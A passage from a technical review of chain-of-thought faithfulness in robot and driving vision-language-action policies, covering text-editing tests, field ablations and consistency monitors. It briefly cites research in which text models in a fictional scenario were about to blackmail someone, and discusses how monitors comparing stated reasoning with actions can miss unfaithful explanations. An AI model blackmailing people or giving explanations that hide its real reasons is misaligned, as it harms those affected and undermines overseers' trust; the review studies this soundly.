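Reinserting a policy's reasoning can change its behaviour even if the words stay the same. When Trinh and colleagues inserted a chain, the markers around it appeared twice instead of once. They checked the effect at one moment in one run by reinserting the chain the policy had just written. The first movement changed by at most 0.024, about a quarter of its largest translation component. The extra markers don't contain the name of any object, so they can't explain why the robot returned to the right task, but they could have made the recovery look larger or smaller than it was. Reinserting the policy's own chains over whole runs would show how much the extra markers affect its behaviour.

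*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a fuller version of this check on three driving policies. Reinserting a policy's own text made no difference at all in any of the 24 experiments.

They also tested whether the meaning of the text mattered. In a simulator, they took text that ORION, one of the policies, had written when it braked, and inserted it when the road was empty. This shortened the distance the car planned to travel over the next three seconds by 0.437 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.846 m. Text that called for acceleration made the car brake more. ORION's text therefore affected its driving, but apparently not through its meaning. An evaluator who tried only the first edit could easily have concluded that the meaning mattered.

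Alpamayo 1.5, another of the policies, responded to what the text meant. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.346 m, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are probably upper bounds, because the policy had not trained on images from this simulator and may have relied on them less than usual. They also found that an obstacle's visual salience limits how much the text influences the policy, which fits the pattern across the LIBERO suites.

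An evaluator can edit the scene as well as the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the policy's reasoning picked out, then checks how the reasoning and planned path respond.

### When a person corrects the chain

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on a real robot arm, using the tasks that were hardest for their policy, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up something that wasn't yellow. Without corrections, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts.

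A person could then interrupt each attempt once with a comment such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning chain to fit the comment, and the policy acted on the new chain for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. Five steps may have been enough because by then the arm was close to the right object or had let go of the one it was holding.

The comparison changed more than the text, because the person also chose when to step in and had information that the policy lacked. Zawalski and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving the same kind of help to OpenVLA and RT-2-X, two policies that don't write reasoning. They used ChatGPT to work the person's comment into these policies' instructions, and neither policy benefited as much. Extra information alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although these were different policies,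 and RT-2-X was about seven times larger.

A closer control would interrupt the robot at the same moments but give it back its own chain, unchanged, for five steps. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the 48-point gain came from the corrected words. The result still makes it unlikely that this policy's text is decorative on these tasks, and it comes from a physical robot rather than a simulator.

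### Ten tasks are not 600 independent tests

The 600 runs per combination in the name-swapping experiment covered only ten tasks. If a policy handles the wine bottle badly, it will probably do so in most of its 60 runs on that task, so those runs aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence. Trinh and colleagues therefore averaged the runs for each task and compared ten pairs of averages.

Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the tasks by how much success changed and adds up the ranks of those that improved. All ten improved when the policy received the correct chain, so the sum was 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, the highest possible. If the chain made no difference, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns, and only one has all ten improving:

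p = 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.001

The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from 31.7 to 63.8 points, and with so few tasks even that range may be too narrow.

The policy always chose its most likely output, and four repeats of 200 runs gave identical results, even on different machines, so more runs from the same starting positions would add no information. New starting positions would make the figure for each task more precise, and new tasks would show how far the result generalises.

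Another laboratory could also get different figures, even when repeats are identical. When Trinh and colleagues rebuilt the software from their earlier experiments, 3 of 200 unedited runs ended differently. So did 9 of 200 runs with a swapped instruction, where the policy was less reliable. They reran the affected conditions instead of comparing results across the two versions of the software.

The simulator determined success from the exact positions of the objects, which removes human error from the scoring. But a simulation can't show whether the effects would be as large with a real camera and gripper.

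### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

A well-controlled edit can show that reasoning affects an action without showing that the reasoning is true. For example, the robot that chose mugs by their handles could pass an editing test.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked whether common tests on text models can recognise a faithful explanation. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that led to the same answer. For example, when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one copy answers no because it has been told she is a researcher, and the other because it has been told she is a lawyer. For the first copy, a good test should rate the explanation about a researcher as more faithful. Guessing would be right half the time.

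None of the tests reliably beat guessing across both models and all four kinds of question. The test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, was right between 41% and 60% of the time. Paraphrasing did best, but beat chance in only five of eight comparisons. These figures may somewhat understate the tests' accuracy, because the models didn't always adopt the false facts. A separate check suggested that they often hadn't on analogy questions.

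The scoring method also affected the results. On fact-checking questions, the inserted-mistake test identified the right explanation 49% of the time when Zaman and Srivastava measured how much the answer's probability changed, but only 7% when they recorded whether the answer itself changed. Ties, which counted as failures, probably explain most of this difference. Robot evaluators face a similar choice, since an edit can move the arm several centimetres and leave the success rate unchanged because the robot still completes the task.

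A test can also detect a real difference but get its direction wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a measure of necessity that clearly separated two models but ranked them in the opposite order to the researchers' prediction.

Unnatural edits are another problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of text models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

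A name swap can produce very unnatural text, such as the instruction to turn the knob on the cream cheese in one of DeepThinkVLA's edited chains. The policy itself wrote the correct chains that Trinh and colleagues supplied, which may be one reason those chains had a larger effect. The comparison with text models is imperfect because a text model can keep reasoning after an edit and correct it, while DeepThinkVLA moves as soon as its chain ends.

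Karnik and colleagues also tried a more natural way to change DeepThinkVLA's text. A second model steered the policy towards correct statements by choosing among the words the policy was already likely to write. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. But over 1,509 episodes, the success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

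Unnatural wording therefore can't fully explain why their edits had so little effect on success. But the steering hardly changed the policy's accuracy at identifying objects, which was already 94.4%, so it didn't test the kind of information that mattered most in the name-swapping experiment.

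## Which parts carry weight: object locations, subtasks, movement descriptions and motor commands

A policy might follow the movement phrase in its chain and ignore the plan above it. Deleting the whole chain can't reveal this, and swapping object names tests only a few words. An evaluator therefore has to test each part separately.

In experiments, written descriptions of the robot's next movement help more than written plans do, at least in training. One might expect plans to be necessary and movement descriptions decorative, because planning resembles the multi-step problems that text models can't solve without writing, while a network can often work out how to move an arm directly from an image. Movement descriptions still leave a lot out, however. A description such as "move left 4 cm" has to be turned into motor commands, and much of what the arm does never appears in the text.

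### Training policies on one field at a time

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes ERVLA, a policy that Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and other institutions trained on 978,743 robot recordings with reasoning chains. The researchers first trained simpler policies that each wrote only some fields (labelled parts) of the chain before acting. These all started from the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and output their actions one token at a time.

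The researchers tested these policies on VLABench. A policy that wrote no chain succeeded in 19.0% of attempts.

| Field written before the action | What it contains | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The task, in a sentence | −1.2 pp |
| Plan | All the subtasks in order | −0.8 pp |
| Subtask | The current step, such as "approach stove knob" | −0.6 pp |
| Free reasoning | Why this step comes next | −1.0 pp |
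| Object boxes | Pixel coordinates of objects | −1.4 pp |
| Gripper position | Pixel coordinates of the gripper now | −0.7 pp |
| Movement phrase | The next motion, such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open" | +4.1 pp |
| Image trajectory | Pixel coordinates that the gripper will pass through next | +4.8 pp |
| All eight fields | | +8.2 pp |

Only the movement phrase and the trajectory helped on their own, and both describe what the arm is about to do. Software computed them from the recorded movements the policy was trained to reproduce, so they approximate the action. Once a policy has written that the arm should go 9 cm left and 3 cm down, it only has to work out the details. The goal, by contrast, mostly repeats the instruction.

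The higher-level fields seemed more useful when combined with these drafts. Free reasoning and the movement phrase together added 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the phrase alone. The subtask, movement phrase and trajectory together added 7.4. No test combined the phrase and trajectory without the subtask, so we can't tell how much the subtask contributed.

These figures show how much training on a field helps, but not whether a finished policy depends on it. Each row is a separately trained network that learned to write its field and then wrote it before acting. The field could have improved the network's internal features, guided the arm at run time, or both. Measuring dependence would require taking one policy that writes all eight fields and editing them one at a time.

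The exact figures also warrant caution, because the paper gives no margins of error and its results are strangely uniform. VLABench has five tracks, which test familiar tasks, new object categories, common sense, indirect instructions and new textures. Six of the eight fields changed success by exactly the same amount on all five. The full chain raised success by exactly 8.2 points on each track, although success without a chain ranged from 7.8% to 30.2%. Separate measurements normally vary more than this, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern.

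Results were less uniform in another of the paper's experiments, which used the same vision-language model with all eight fields but left the chain out of half the training examples. The average gain was 3.8 points, with a gain of 10.4 on indirect instructions and a loss of 5.2 on common sense. The effect of chains also varied widely across other models. On familiar tasks, chains lowered PaliGemma-2's success rate from 26.8% to 15.4% and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 24.8% to 40.8%. PaliGemma-2 was one of the weakest models in the comparison, and Qwen3-VL-8B was the strongest.

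The gap between fields that describe motion and fields that don't is probably large enough to take seriously. But a drop of about one point is weak evidence that writing down a goal or plan is harmful.

### How inaccurate boxes made policies worse

The researchers then repeated the field study, but trained each policy on BridgeData V2, the collection of real recordings, with the same fields before training it on VLABench. For the policy without chains, this extra training raised success from 19.0% to 25.2%. The table shows how much each kind of chain changed success compared with a policy that had the same training but no chains.

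| Fields | No pre-training | Bridge pre-training | Bridge pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boxes | −1.4 pp | −6.1 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Gripper position | −0.7 pp | −5.6 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Movement phrase | +4.1 pp | +2.0 pp | +1.9 pp |
| Image trajectory | +4.8 pp | +1.4 pp | +3.0 pp |
| Subtask, movement phrase and trajectory | +7.4 pp | +3.7 pp | +4.4 pp |
| All eight | +8.2 pp | +2.5 pp | +4.0 pp |

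Boxes and gripper positions on their own did little harm to policies trained on VLABench, but did more harm to those trained on Bridge. The VLABench labels came from replaying the recordings in a simulator, which tracks where everything is. Bridge contains real recordings, so software has to estimate positions, and it makes mistakes. If a cup stands still for two frames but its box jumps 20 pixels to the right, the network has to learn to write different text for nearly identical images, and then to produce a movement that follows from that text. The researchers call this damage "CoT contamination".

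*Fast ECoT* found a similar instability in an earlier policy, whose reasoning chains could give the same object different names from one moment to the next.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. The researchers say they used the same camera geometry to label the gripper's present position and its future trajectory. Yet after Bridge pre-training, including the position lowered performance by 5.6 points, while including the trajectory still raised it by 1.4. Perhaps the trajectory contains enough information about the next action to outweigh its errors, while the present position adds little to what the image already shows.

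Reasoning dropout removed most of the harm. It left the chain out of half the examples, so the network also had to learn the movement directly from the image, which probably made it less sensitive to a wrong box. Even with dropout, policies that wrote only the subtask, movement phrase and trajectory now did slightly better than policies that wrote all eight fields.

### Why more chains didn't help

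*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports that errors in the labels do not average out as the amount of data grows, at least for policies that output their actions one token at a time. The researchers added as many as four collections of recordings with full chains and used dropout throughout.

| Pre-training data | VLABench, familiar tasks | LIBERO-Long |
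|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 88.6% |
| Bridge | +1.0 pp | +0.6 pp |
| Bridge and one more collection | −1.8 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Bridge and two more | −1.2 pp | −1.4 pp |
| Bridge and three more | −3.6 pp | −2.4 pp |

The researchers' explanation is that each action token depends on all the text before it, so a misplaced bounding box or a wrong phrase becomes part of the input for the movement. The reasoning chains also vary in length and quality, and they vary more in larger collections.

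This is plausible, but the experiment lacks a control in which the same recordings are added without chains. The collections also differ in their robots, cameras and tasks, which could explain some of the decline.

### How ERVLA uses chains without writing them

ERVLA can move without writing anything first. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and stores intermediate results at each layer. A second network, the action head, uses these results to gradually turn random numbers into a chunk of movements. During training, the vision-language model also learns to write reasoning chains for about half of the examples. Training also adjusts both networks to reduce errors in the movements, which makes the stored results more useful for moving the arm.

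The researchers added another training task, in which the vision-language model proposes five possible action chunks and estimates how far each is from the recorded one. They withheld these proposals from the action head because it might learn to copy them.

They tested ERVLA on VLABench and on LIBERO-Plus, which also changes the robot's starting position. By default, it acted without writing chains.

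| Version | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| Full ERVLA | 86.9% | 53.2% |
| No training on chains | 70.8% | 40.9% |
| Trained on chains, but without the five proposals | 61.9% | 39.2% |
| Trained on chains, action head can see the proposal stage | 84.7% | 47.2% |

Training on chains added 16.1 points on LIBERO-Plus, even though the policy wrote none during the test. These chains were functional, but they can't have been load-bearing because the arm had no text to follow. The paper doesn't compare ERVLA with its text on and off at test time, so the chains might still affect the arm when the policy does write them.

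The gain also depended on other parts of the design. Leaving out the five proposals reduced performance by 25.0 points, more than leaving out the chains did. No version left out both, so we can't tell how much the chains would help without the proposals.

Chain training helped most when the robot started in an unfamiliar position. Success there rose from 43.2% to 75.3%, a gain of 32.1 points, compared with 14.5 for reworded instructions. This fits the field study, where the most useful fields described how the gripper should move from its current position. If chains mainly taught the network to understand language, we might expect a larger gain for reworded instructions instead. But the researchers didn't train versions of ERVLA on single fields, so this explanation is only a guess.

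### Forcing an action partway through the chain

To find out what a policy depends on at run time, an evaluator has to change the text while the network stays the same. *Fast ECoT* did this by cutting the chain short. Let *A* be the action after the full chain, and *Aᵢ* the action that the policy gives when forced to act after only *i* steps of reasoning. The score is the distance between them:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

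The paper calls the sum of the absolute differences between matching numbers in the two actions "action faithfulness". It measures dependence on the missing text, so despite the name, a high score doesn't show that the text is true.

In an invented example, the action consists of three numbers, for how many centimetres the arm moves left, forward and down.

| Text before the forced action | Left, forward, down | Distance from the final action |
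|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Plan | 0, 1, 1 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Plan and subtask | 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Plan, subtask and movement phrase | 2, 1, 3 | 0 |

The policy was only 1 cm from its final action before it wrote anything. The plan moved it further away, and the later text brought it back. The distance fell from 3 cm to 0 when the policy wrote the movement phrase, which suggests that the phrase affects the action. However, an evaluator who looked only at the last two rows would overestimate how much the policy needed its reasoning.

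In the real results, too, the distance was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning at all, probably because it had started from a policy that could already act without reasoning. This makes the larger distances after partial chains harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the policy without dropout, so a chain that stopped halfway was an unfamiliar input. The interruption itself may have disrupted the policy, which might have recovered only because the full chain had the usual format.

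The scores by step therefore can't show which field matters most, but they are more useful for comparing ways of running the same policy. Fast ECoT speeds up reasoning by writing all the fields at the same time, each based on the text from the previous moment. It scored close to the original method for most steps, and slightly lower when only the object boxes were missing. The researchers suggest that boxes one moment out of date may have less influence on the action. A faster version, which moves the arm while the text is still updating, generally scored lower.

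The measure has another weakness on a real robot arm, because it adds a 2 cm shift, a small rotation and the closing of the gripper into one total, though these are different kinds of quantity. Depending on how each number is scaled, one change in the gripper command could outweigh every change in direction. Reporting the seven numbers separately would show whether a missing field affected where the arm went or when it grasped.

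### Letting the plan go out of date

*Fast ECoT* also indirectly tests whether a policy follows its higher-level text. It compares several ways of running a policy on a real Franka arm, with 180 trials each. In one, the policy writes the full chain at every step. In another, it updates the lower-level text at every step but keeps higher-level text, such as the plan and the subtask, for five steps.

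| How the policy updates its text | Success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at every step | 64.0% | 5.6 seconds |
| Higher-level text every five steps | 47.8% | 4.3 seconds |
| All fields in the background while the arm moves | 70.0% | 0.7 seconds |

Keeping the higher-level text for five steps lowered success by 16.2 points, which is probably too much to be chance. If that text were purely decorative, its age shouldn't matter. Success may have dropped because an old subtask can be wrong even when the plan is still right. For example, the chain might still include "lower the gripper to the lemon" after the robot has picked the lemon up.

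But the version that updated its text in the background also acted on old text, and it did best. It may have made up for this by reacting faster. In simulation, keeping the higher-level text for five steps lowered performance by only 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. A better test would keep the speed the same and freeze only the plan, then only the subtask.

A policy could depend heavily on the current subtask and hardly at all on the rest of the plan. In the Bridge recordings, only 8.4% of the plan's text changed from one step to the next on average, so a plan that is five steps old is often still accurate. But the subtask changes when the robot has to do something new, such as closing the gripper. Even the subtask isn't always necessary, since Black and colleagues' household robot still did well without writing one.

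### Selecting the text that predicts good actions

*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* describes R&B-EnCoRe, a four-step method that uses the network itself to select which reasoning fields to keep. In tests on robot arms, the method starts with seven fields: the plan, the visible objects, the subtask and the reason for it, the movement phrase and the reason for it, and the gripper position.

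1. Build many different chains for each recorded demonstration by leaving out fields at random.
2. Train one network to do two jobs. As a policy, it sees the scene and writes a chain and an action. As an explainer, it also sees the recorded action and writes a chain that fits it.
3. Have the explainer propose several chains for each demonstration, and give each one a weight.
4. Select one chain at random, with higher weights making selection more likely, and train a new policy on the selected chains.

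With *o* for the images and instruction, *z* for the chain, *a* for the recorded action and *q* for the explainer's probabilities, the weight is:

w(z) = π(a | z, o) × π(z | o) / q(z | o, a)

The first factor is large if the chain makes the recorded action more likely. The rest lowers the weight of a chain that the network would be unlikely to write unless it already knew the action.

Suppose two chains are equally likely in both jobs, so only the first factor matters. The network gives the recorded action a probability of 0.6 with the chain that includes a movement phrase and 0.2 with the chain that doesn't. The method then selects the chain with the phrase 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time.

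This comes closer to measuring run-time influence than the ERVLA field study does, because it compares different text in the same network and the same scene. But it measures only whether text helps predict a good action, and a robot might benefit from a correct phrase without following a wrong one.

On LIBERO-90, the method tended to keep the short fields (the movement phrase, the gripper position and the subtask) rather than the longer reasons beside them. It kept the list of visible objects in only about 20% of chains. Policies trained on the selected chains, which were half as long as the full ones, succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, compared with 78.6% for policies that wrote every field and 75.9% for policies that wrote none.

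The result for movement phrases agrees with the ERVLA study, but the result for gripper positions doesn't. In the ERVLA study, gripper positions lowered success slightly even when the labels came from a simulator. The two studies used different models, labels and measures, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

### Object locations and a planted weather report

Robots may still benefit from writing down where some objects are, despite the low rate for visible objects. When R&B-EnCoRe was applied to the object list alone to select individual objects, success on LIBERO-90 rose to 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for policies that listed every object. For the task of putting ketchup in a drawer, the full list included a plate and a bowl, while the selected list included only the objects that mattered.

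The value of object locations therefore depends on which objects the policy lists. This may partly explain why boxes didn't help in the ERVLA study, whose chains also included irrelevant objects, such as a frying pan in a task about a moka pot.

The researchers tested R&B-EnCoRe on walking and wheeled robots with chains that included a field that should be useless, a subjective description of the weather. The method cut this field more than any other, but 36.7% of the selected chains still contained it. If each field started in half of the chains, as in the main navigation experiment, the method removed only about a quarter of the weather descriptions.

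The formula suggests why so many survived. If a sentence about the weather has no effect on the action, chains with and without it get about the same weight. The method is therefore better at removing text that misleads the policy than text that does nothing, and a field that survives the selection could still be decorative. The method cut object lists on LIBERO-90 from about 80% of chains to 20%, so full lists probably harmed the policy's predictions somewhat. Long lists may also have received less weight because small errors in the network's probabilities add up over many tokens.

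The researchers also tested the resulting policies on a real WidowX arm. Across nine tasks, the policy trained on selected chains succeeded in 94 of 117 trials, compared with 74 for a policy trained on every field and 62 for one trained without chains. The choice of fields in the training chains therefore seems to have mattered, even though text generation was turned off during the trials.

### Whether movement phrases steer the arm

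The evidence that movement phrases are functional is fairly consistent. They helped policies in the ERVLA study both with and without pre-training, and R&B-EnCoRe favoured them without being instructed to.

It is less clear whether policies rely on movement descriptions. When Karnik and colleagues reversed the intended action in DeepThinkVLA's text, the gripper's commands changed no more often than they did with gibberish. But DeepThinkVLA writes loose sentences, and its training never required them to match the next few centimetres of motion. A policy that has always written "move left 9 cm" just before moving 9 cm to the left is more likely to have learned to rely on the phrase.

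An evaluator could test this by changing only the direction in the phrase. If the plan, the subtask and the boxes all still point to a mug on the left but the phrase reads "move right", the arm's first movement would show which text the policy follows. The reverse test would change only the subtask. A policy might use the phrase to choose its next movement and the subtask to choose the object, in which case both would affect its behaviour.

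### The motor commands that no phrase describes

A movement phrase leaves much of the action unspecified, even if the policy always follows it. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, a typical phrase specifies moving the arm back 3 cm, left 9 cm and down 3 cm, and keeping the gripper open. On LIBERO, the policy then outputs a chunk of 10 movements, or 70 numbers.

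Suppose the phrase is "move down 3 cm" and the gripper is just above a mug. The arm could descend 0.3 cm in each of the 10 movements. It could also drop 2.5 cm in the first two movements and the remaining 0.5 cm over the other eight. Both fit the phrase, but the second might knock the mug over.

The labelling software also mentions a direction only if the arm moves more than a threshold distance in it, because otherwise the text would be full of jitter. But a sideways correction of a few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close around a handle or hit it. If the correction is below the threshold, a policy that reproduces its training data perfectly will make the movement without mentioning it.

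Reasoning that sounds like motor control can describe something the policy doesn't directly control, such as force. In one simulated run in *Fast ECoT*, a policy holding a bowl wrote "Apply gradual pressure to grip the bowl firmly", and the movement phrase beside it was "stop". The policy's action has one number for opening or closing the gripper and none for force, so it couldn't have specified a gradual pressure even if the text had influenced it.

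In another run, the subtask was to rotate clockwise, while the movement phrase included a counterclockwise rotation. The arm couldn't have followed both.

In most of these policies, these details come mainly through the bypass path. ERVLA's action head can look up the stored results for the images and the instruction at every layer. When the policy writes no text, it relies entirely on this route and still succeeds in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus attempts. A written chain would add information to this route, but the action head could still use the image and instruction results.

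The time a robot spends writing text can also affect its motor commands, whatever the text says. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* reports that a WidowX arm took more than five seconds per step when it wrote every field, and that the resulting lag in control often made objects slip from the gripper. Selecting fewer fields cut the time to about three seconds. Speed can distort a removal test in this way too, because removing text also shortens the delay. Making the robot pause for as long as the text would have taken would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the words.

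A similar pair of tests can separate the role of the movement phrase from that of the motor commands below it. First, the evaluator moves the mug 1 cm and gives the policy the chain it generated before the move. If the gripper still lands on the mug, the correction came from the image. Then the evaluator puts the mug back and changes "left" to "right" in the phrase. If the arm goes right, the direction came from the text. The same policy could show both results, using the text to choose a direction and the image to determine exactly where the arm stops.

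## Why an explanation that matches the action may still not have caused it

A monitor watching a robot at work can usually only compare what the robot wrote with what it did, because it can't rewrite the text or move a mug to see what happens. This comparison can catch a robot that writes "pick up the soup" and grasps the cream cheese, but it misses the robot that chose mugs by their handles while its text pointed to their colour, because that robot's text and movements matched.

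Grasping the cream cheese is a failure of consistency because the action doesn't match the explanation. An explanation that leaves out the real reason for an action is unfaithful even if the two match, so developers can greatly reduce inconsistency without making the text any more faithful.

### When the robot departs from its plan

*Do What You Say* tries to make the robot's actions match its written plan. Its policy builds on π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and writes the steps of the task, the steps it has finished and the next step. With the smallest training dataset, this text was correct on all the familiar tasks. Most failures came from movements that didn't follow the text.

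The researchers left the trained policy alone and chose among the actions it might take:

1. The policy writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup", and generates ten different action sequences for it.
2. A simulator plays out each sequence until the policy is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o looks at images from before and after the sequence and judges whether the robot completed the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

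The table shows success rates for the policy trained on the largest dataset.

| Test | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

Selection can't help if none of the ten sequences works. With the smallest dataset, success on new combinations fell from 18% to 16%, though that test had only two tasks.

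These figures measure task success, and the paper doesn't report how often the movements matched the plan. They also depend on near-perfect predictions, because the robot was tested in the same simulator that previewed its actions. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and either could be wrong.

A small calculation shows why selection says little about the policy itself. Imagine a policy that ignores its text completely. Whatever it writes, it grasps the soup 30% of the time and the cream cheese 70% of the time. If its plan is to pick up the soup, the chance that at least one of ten sequences does so is

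1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

With a perfect judge, the robot's actions would match this plan 97% of the time instead of 30%, but the policy would still not use its text.

Editing the text would now change what the robot does, because GPT-4o reads the plan when it selects an action. To find out whether the policy itself uses the text, an evaluator would have to turn off GPT-4o's selection.

### Scoring a car's explanations

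Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving policy from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, then plans a trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the action stage can look up stored results for the camera images and the car's recent motion, as well as for the text. These bypass paths let the images and motion affect the trajectory without going through the explanation, so the two can differ.

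In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. Only the object score is about the scene. The action score compares the text with the trajectory, so the overall figure is not the share of explanations that matched the scene.

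The object score is

(objects both mentioned and present) ÷ (objects mentioned or relevant)

Suppose the car is following a van, another car is in the next lane and a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement. The policy writes "keep distance to the van ahead". This explanation mentions one of three relevant objects, so it scores 33%, even if the van is the only reason for the car's speed. A measure that rewards listing every relevant object will give a low score to an explanation that names only the cause.

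The same problem affects the 94 "missed pedestrians", which came from 282 runs with usable obstacle data. A pedestrian counted as relevant if they were within 30 m ahead of or behind the car and 15 m to either side. The count could therefore include somebody on the pavement behind the car, and the policy might have detected pedestrians that the text didn't mention. Still, a monitor can't use this text as a list of the people nearby.

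The car continued in 37.9% of cases where the stated action was a stop. A trajectory counted as a stop only if the planned speed fell below 0.5 m/s by the end. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² needs about 7 seconds to stop. If its trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, as in the later Alpamayo 1.5, the car is still moving at about 1.1 m/s at the end. It would be counted as failing to stop, so the true rate of contradictions may be lower.

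The mean consistency of 48.3% is harder to interpret because it is lower than every rate that Mayumu and colleagues give for individual actions: 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing down, and 100% for keeping lane and for nudging to one side. They also count 78 mismatches but rate 53.3% of runs, or about 160, as having low consistency. They used keywords to find the stated action, so many explanations may have scored low because the software recognised no action in them. The mean therefore does not show that the car contradicts its text half the time.

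Each of the 100 clips appears three times in the 300 runs, so the runs are also not 300 independent tests. For 88 of the clips, the explanation changed when only the random seed changed.

### Why bends in the road confuse the comparison

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found much lower agreement on sideways movement. When Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it would go left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 59 of 121 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155. Both rates are about what chance would produce.

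The researchers determined direction from the end of the trajectory, which can mislead on a bend. A car that follows a right-hand bend with a radius of 300 m for 60 m ends up about 6 m to the right of its original straight-line path. If it also moves half a metre to the left within its lane, its action matches a written explanation about nudging left, but it still ends up 5.5 m to the right. Bends may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

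The study also describes the released Alpamayo-R1 as trained only with supervised learning. NVIDIA reports in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. If the released version lacks that training, the scores from Mayumu and colleagues don't test NVIDIA's claim.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) accounted for bends in the road by measuring Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories relative to the lane. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from simulated copies of real drives. They first judged the explanations without looking at the trajectories and found 50 unreliable, mostly because these included something the scene didn't support. One, for example, described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match their trajectories.

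They then asked language models to detect the mismatches. The models' F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.62 with raw coordinates and 0.65 to 0.82 with positions relative to the lane. F1 penalises both missed mismatches and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

These mismatches are worth detecting, since people judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. But a perfect consistency monitor would have missed those 2, because the trajectories matched their explanations, which had also passed the reliability check. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

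### Agreement without dependence

An explanation and an action can agree because they have the same cause. For example, a driving policy told to turn left may write "turn left" and plan a left turn without using its written explanation to plan the turn.

This may be what happens in AutoVLA, another policy in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The researchers edited the text of AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, then measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories. From the distance for each edit, they subtracted the distance caused by a harmless paraphrase. The two columns come from different datasets.

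| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory went the stated way | 187 of 202 | 71 of 155 |
| Effect of deleting the text | 0.45 m | 0.01 m |
| Effect of rewriting the decision | 0.20 m | 0.64 m |
| Effect of negating the decision | 0.02 m | 0.60 m |
| Effect of inserting a decision from another scene | 0.01 m | 0.48 m |
| Effect of blanking the cameras | 2.37 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA went in the direction it had written 93% of the time. But removing the text changed its trajectory more than changing the decision in it, and two of the three changed decisions had almost no effect. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changed decisions, although its direction often seemed to contradict its text. A monitor that judged the policies by agreement would rate AutoVLA as more trustworthy. Editing the text gives stronger evidence of what causes the movement, and it suggests that the text matters more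 in Alpamayo 1.5, though the largest effect was only about a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

The car's own speed is another possible shared cause. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which driving planners hardly reacted to badly corrupted images but reacted strongly to changes in the recorded speed. Suppose a car is already slowing down as it approaches a crossing. It could plan to keep slowing because of its recent motion, then write that it is slowing for a pedestrian. The pedestrian is there and the car slows down, so the explanation passes every check against the scene and the trajectory. The error would show only if the pedestrian appeared while the car was moving at a steady speed.

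Training data can make this worse when its reasons were added after the actions were recorded, as in Zawalski and colleagues' robot chains. The added reasons may be wrong because, as *XCoT-VLA* (2026) notes, the same motion can have different causes. If a human driver slowed down to look for an address, software might attribute the slowing to a nearby pedestrian. A policy trained on that label would learn a plausible but wrong explanation.

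### Better driving without better explanations

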